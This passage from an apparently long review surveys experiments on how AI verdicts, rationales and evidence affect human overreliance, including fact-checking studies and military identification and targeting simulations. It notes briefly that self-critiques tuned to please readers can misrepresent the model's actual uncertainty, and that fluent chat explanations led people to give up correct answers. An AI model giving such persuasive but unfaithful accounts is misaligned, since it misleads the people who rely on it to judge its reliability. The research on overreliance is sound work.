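People given reasons for the verdict were slightly more willing to accept it, and people given reasons for doubt were slightly warier, as one would expect. The groups hardly differed in their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so it is fair to say that the experiment found no effect. Some readers said the uncertainty explanations confused them, which is understandable because a single explanation could list one passage that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it.

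Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this experiment and also compares two ways of generating uncertainty explanations. The version that kept closely to the agreements and conflicts in the text that had influenced the model's certainty was more faithful, but people rated the looser version as more helpful. Developers who tune self-critiques to please readers could therefore end up with readable explanations that don't reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

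Sun warns that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either explanation, because everyone could also open the documents, which may have made up for weak explanations. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, whereas most of Kim's participants ignored links that led to outside pages. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Fluent text partly replaced looking at the evidence, although it did no measurable harm here. People also followed the AI less on the claims where they said they had used the evidence, though they may have turned to the evidence because they already had doubts.

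### Evidence without a verdict

If most of the benefit comes from the evidence, a system could show only the evidence and leave the verdict to the reader. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to check whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to actual users in late 2023 and early 2024, and specially trained raters had determined which were accurate.

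The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited through Prolific who worked without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did about 11 points better. Giving only those sentences to people and taking their majority verdict raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

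The main experiments asked what kind of help people should get on these uncertain sentences. Ten separate groups, with about 72 people each, took part:

- One group had no help.
- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected from them, which the researchers call evidence.
- Six saw some combination of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence score.
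- One saw two complete outputs with opposite verdicts side by side, as in a debate.

As in Si's experiment, there were only two possible answers, so R and W can be calculated even for groups that never saw the verdict. For the group that saw reasoning with a verdict, W is an estimate from the group's other two figures, so d' and c in that row are also approximate.

| What people saw | R | W | Correct answers | d' | c |
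|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 38.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 55% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Reasoning with a verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It raised R by about 15 points and W by about 16, so it mostly pushed people towards the AI's answer. Adding the confidence score gave a similar result, with an R of 84% and a significant rise in W. People who saw the verdict and the confidence score without reasoning also accepted significantly more wrong verdicts than people with no help. The rise was not quite significant for the verdict alone, which fits the general finding that a verdict persuades more when something accompanies it.

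Of the forms of help, only the quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. This is what Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability predicts.

Showing two opposed outputs avoided overreliance but did not improve accuracy. With this format, people were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help, and they did no better even where the AI's main verdict was right. It had twice as much text as the next longest format, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it. They had also not trained the model to argue both sides. Search results without selected quotations made little difference to accuracy (68.7%), so picking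 out the relevant lines seems to be the useful part of the AI's work.

Every group that had help also had warnings. The tutorial said that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, a banner read "Be careful - this could be misleading", and a label on each verdict said that it could be incorrect. People still accepted many more wrong verdicts when reasoning came with them, so the warnings did not solve the problem. W might have been even higher without the warnings, but the experiment had no group that could test this.

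The evidence for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. Nine kinds of help were each compared with no help, so there was a fair chance that at least one would look significantly better by luck, and the p-value for the overall gain from quotations was not especially low, at 0.023.

A more basic limit is that a system that hides its verdict still chooses the evidence. On these sentences the AI's 50 runs had split almost evenly, so the web pages it found may well have supported both answers. The experiment left out cases where the AI was confident, and an AI that is confident and wrong could select six accurate quotations that all support the wrong answer. Sun also warns of cherry-picking and notes that readers will find it harder to detect when the documents are long or complicated.

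The ranking of the formats also changes outside the uncertain cases. Jain and colleagues report that some of the more leading formats did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so the best policy was to let it decide without human input.

### What practice and pay changed

In a follow-up, all the earlier participants could rate sentences with the help of the quotations, so that each sentence got several ratings. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining these ratings with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI combined with unaided people. This is one of the few demonstrations of complementary performance on a realistic task where the AI outperforms people.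 But the unaided ratings came from the first round, before people had practised, so part of the two-point gain over the combination with unaided people may come from experience rather than the quotations.

A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. By then, people without help were right about 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing everything, including the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, significantly worse than no help. Participants could join more than one experiment in this round, so the groups were less separate than before.

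The reversal makes sense because the AI was still right only 60.5% of the time on these sentences, so as people pulled further ahead of it, each push towards its answer did more harm to their accuracy. If an organisation tested its display on new staff, the display could be making experienced staff less accurate a year later, and the organisation would not notice unless it kept comparing them with people who worked unaided.

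Paying people for accuracy did not fix overreliance. In a separate test, people who got at least 80% of their ratings right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they were evidently trying harder. With the same bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unaided people. In Vasconcelos's mazes, a higher reward had lowered W. The difference may be that following a line through a maze exposes every error, while spending an extra minute on a plausible argument about a web page often does not.

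### The cost in time

People were slower with each of the nine kinds of help than without the AI. They took longest with search results alone, probably because they had to read through them. Quotations also added a lot of time, perhaps because people followed the links. The bonus slowed people further. In the follow-up with quotations, people rated about 15 sentences an hour. Unaided people in the first round rated about 25 an hour, but they worked on the full set, which was easier on average, so the quotations account for only part of the difference.

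At 15 sentences an hour, one person would need about 130 hours to check all 1,918 sentences and about 19 hours to check the 280 uncertain ones. Sending people only the uncertain cases therefore makes the method practical, but it requires an AI whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues also relied on several ratings per sentence, which multiplies the hours.

Showing people evidence without a verdict saves them from searching for it, but they still have to judge the claim. People given the evidence and plenty of time tend to do this themselves. When Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment, they set no time limit and asked people whether each claim was true. Participants read the documents and mostly ignored the AI. To get them to consider its verdict, the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim.

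That makes it a poor fit for several kinds of decision. A crew or an emergency doctor with a minute to act cannot read six quotations. In other cases, such as predicting reoffending, no available evidence settles the question. Sometimes the evidence exists but the reader cannot interpret it. The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment could seldom name a disease from its photograph, so removing the AI's verdict would have left them worse off.

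Readers also need to see where evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues removed website names so that people would not rely on reputation, and participants complained that they could not fully trust the documents. Some instead guessed at reliability from the style of the text and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

Jain and colleagues found that varying the form of help with the AI's confidence was no more accurate than using one form throughout. They showed people quotations when the AI was unsure and its verdict and reasoning when it was fairly sure, and they skipped the human check when it was very sure.

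## Military identification tasks and staff tools

Even an air-defence crew with a minute to act could perhaps read a sentence or two of reasons beside a track flag, but nobody appears to have tested whether this would lead the crew to accept more wrong flags or fewer. The military experiments found so far compare an AI adviser with a human one, or a label with no label. In none of them did some air-defence operators see a bare classification while others saw the same classification with a written rationale.

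### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds per round. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The suggestions came without reasons and were right or wrong at random.

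People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. People therefore changed their answers in up to 46% of disagreements, counting both right and wrong advice. Most participants had little basis for telling right advice from wrong, since they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would yield 2.5.

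Horowitz and Kahn focused on how much people knew about AI. The predicted rate of switching to the algorithm's answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, but people who switch less often may only be warier. Participants who had done badly when practicing provide better evidence that knowledge helped. Among them, about half of the switches that changed the result corrected a mistake for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

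In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

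Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. The figures do not support this conclusion, because the 45% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. Taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. It almost certainly includes everyone whose first answer already matched the advice and who therefore had nothing to change.

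Subtracting that count from half the trials gives a rough estimate of how often right advice changed an answer. The public switched to a right answer about 80 times and to a wrong one 143 times, so the AI's advice hurt them more often than it helped. The cadets switched to a right answer perhaps 30 times and to a wrong one 20 times. They seem to have been better at choosing when to switch, although their numbers are small.

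It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and teaching about AI, but the cadets also correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is weak evidence against skill as the explanation. Another possible explanation is that the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a familiar tool.

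The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this study the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

### Deciding whether to strike

People deferred to AI advice much more often in a simulation reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and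 participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they ended up giving the robot's answer in about 91% of the cases where it was right (R) and 66% of those where it was wrong (W). Without the robot, these rates would have been about 72% and 28%. W rose by twice as much as R, so an adviser with this effect would improve accuracy only if it were right more than two-thirds of the time.

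In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was higher, at 67.3%. The same arithmetic applied to this experiment implies that people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. That contradicts Holbrook's regression, so the split between R and W is less certain than the overall deference.

"Overtrust" may be too harsh a word for some of this, since participants never learned the right answers, found the task hard, and rated the robot as more capable than themselves.

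The second experiment also compared ways of delivering the advice. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its classification in a text box, 68.9% with a talking machine, and 67.9% with a talking humanoid. None of the machines gave reasons for its classification, so this comparison does not measure the effect of rationales.

Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the labels were either right or wrong. They made no detectable difference to the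 cadets' decisions. Each cadet saw 12 clips, which gave only about 320 decisions for each kind of label, so the study could have missed a shift of five percentage points.

The two results are consistent if people rely on a label when they cannot judge for themselves. The Australians could see the rifle, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. A radar operator is in a similar position to Holbrook's participants because the operator cannot see the aircraft. Labels may therefore be fairly harmless on a camera feed but not on a radar track.

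*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest military study, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion. A co-author, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, and that more detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

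This is some reassurance that soldiers won't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is much weaker evidence about wrong recommendations, because neither summary gives separate approval rates for right and wrong advice. People who approve fewer of the strikes an AI recommends may be rejecting bad targets, good ones or both. When explanations closed the gap, soldiers presumably approved more of the AI's strikes. The abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but a rationale that raised approval of both right and wrong recommendations would also close the gap.

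*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at two US war colleges. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured their stated attitudes towards AI systems and does not show which errors they would catch.

### A bare verdict against a conversation

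The study that comes closest to comparing AI flags with and without written reasons is from drone security. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with some AI experience audit 20 alerts about possible attacks on a drone network. The AI was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw only the verdict, another could explore charts and data on a dashboard, and a third could question a language model (Llama 3.1) that had the same evidence. Participants answered before and after using their display.

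| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |

Copying the AI every time would have scored 70%, almost as much as the chat group scored. The chat and the dashboard corrected mistakes about equally often, but people who used the chat nearly always gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data. With 19 people per group and six wrong alerts, the estimated gap between chat and dashboard is imprecise. The participants were not soldiers, and they reviewed incidents after the event rather than during a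 live missile threat.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The adviser first recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, then recommended protecting civilians. After the first message, 30 cadets changed their choice, and 28 of those changed it again after the second. The robot and the human had about the same influence.

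The dilemma has no right answer, so it cannot yield R or W, and no group answered three times without advice. Still, the last argument the cadets read seems to have strongly influenced their answers. An officer who gets the case for a strike from one staff section and the objections from another may decide differently depending on which arrives last. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, which is one reason to put both sides in a single rationale.

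### Tools already in use

Targeting staffs already use AI recommendations on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to identify targets. Before 2026, an Army corps using the system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

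Kahn and colleagues report speeds and staff numbers for Maven, but not whether its users see reasons, sources or alternatives beside a recommendation. They also do not establish to what extent officers use language models to draft assessments. That use would matter most here, because a staff officer who asks a model to assess the enemy's intentions gets an argument for a conclusion, whether or not anyone has decided that the model should give rationales.

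The number of recommendations limits how carefully anyone can read them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. Checking each of those 50 for five minutes would take more than four hours. Kahn and colleagues say that early press reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders had settled much of the trade-off between R and W before operators saw any names.

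### How far the experiments carry over

A rationale might help only one of air-defence crews and planning staffs, because their deadlines are so different. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, almost all the time the Patriot crew had. A crew would either ignore it or read it instead of checking other instruments. A planning staff with an afternoon to decide is more like the radiologists and fact-checkers in earlier experiments, so those results are a better guide to its behaviour than to a crew's.

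Training could make operators more or less likely to accept wrong recommendations. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but Patriot training had encouraged crews to trust the system. The trial with AI-trained physicians showed that general training about AI is not enough. Operators probably need practice with the particular mistakes their system makes.

The main reason to expect a higher W in the field than in the aircraft and missile simulations is that AI errors are rarer in the field. The AI in the simulations was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

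The harm from different errors is also far more unequal than in a quiz, and which error is worse varies. Shooting at a friendly aircraft can kill its crew, and ignoring a real missile can kill everyone at the battery. Even in a simulation, Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. A military test should therefore report W separately for wrong "hostile" flags and wrong "friendly" ones.

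Almost all the participants decided alone, whereas a battery reports to a command centre. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the organisation is at fault, and they propose experiments on teams. Written reasons may matter more in a chain of command than for a single operator. A flag passed up the chain is still recognisable as a machine's label, but when an officer repeats a rationale in a briefing, the commander may not know that a program wrote it.

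Soldiers, unlike Bansal's participants, may never learn whether they were right. Holbrook and colleagues point out that those who count the dead sometimes assume that people killed in strikes were combatants unless proven otherwise. If an armed force trained or evaluated a system on such records, it would count wrong acceptances as successes, and the measured W would be close to zero even if the true W were high.

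### A test that would answer the question

The missing experiment would have air-defence operators work through simulated contacts using one of three displays: a track flag alone, the flag with a one-sided rationale, or the flag with a two-sided one. The testers would plant some wrong classifications among the flags. These errors should copy real failures, such as a friendly aircraft that descends towards the battery with a broken IFF set. The model should generate the arguments for them, since people may write better or worse ones. Both rationales should be the same length, perhaps 40 words, to separate the effect of objections from the effect of extra reading.

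Suppose that operators accept 40% of wrong flags without a rationale, and the testers want to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance (power) of detecting a real rise, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 judgements of wrong flags

This assumes independent judgements, but one operator's judgements are correlated because some people are more trusting than others. If the correlation within a person is 0.1 and each person faces ten seeded errors, the number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 730 judgements, which means 73 people per group and 219 in all. Testing all three pairs of displays with a stricter threshold raises this to about 98 people per group. Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten takes about 290 per group. If a crew decides together, the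 study needs that many crews instead of people.

Seeding ten errors per person would change how people behave. In a session of 50 contacts, one flag in five would be wrong, and an operator who caught two or three would conclude that the system was unreliable and start checking everything. W would fall in all three groups, perhaps so far that the displays no longer produced different results, and the test would measure how people treat a bad system. To include ten errors at a more realistic rate of 2%, each person would have to judge 500 contacts, which takes over eight hours at one a minute.

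| Seeded errors per person | Judgements of wrong flags per group | People per group | Contacts per person if 2% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 50 |
| 2 | 425 | 212 | 100 |
| 5 | 540 | 108 | 250 |
| 10 | 730 | 73 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,120 | 56 | 1,000 |

Showing each person fewer errors makes the test more realistic but requires more people, and few armies can spare hundreds of qualified operators. The best compromise is probably to hide the errors in simulator training that crews already do, with two to five per person over several months. This training would include plenty of right flags, so measuring R would take almost no extra work. The testers should also record which instruments operators consult, to see whether a rationale raises W because operators skip those checks or because it persuades operators who have made them.

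Debriefing is hard to time. Crews who hear about each error straight after the exercise will be more alert in the next one and will warn their colleagues. If the testers wait until the end, some crews will spend months believing they were right to shoot down a friendly aircraft, and may act on that belief in a real battery.
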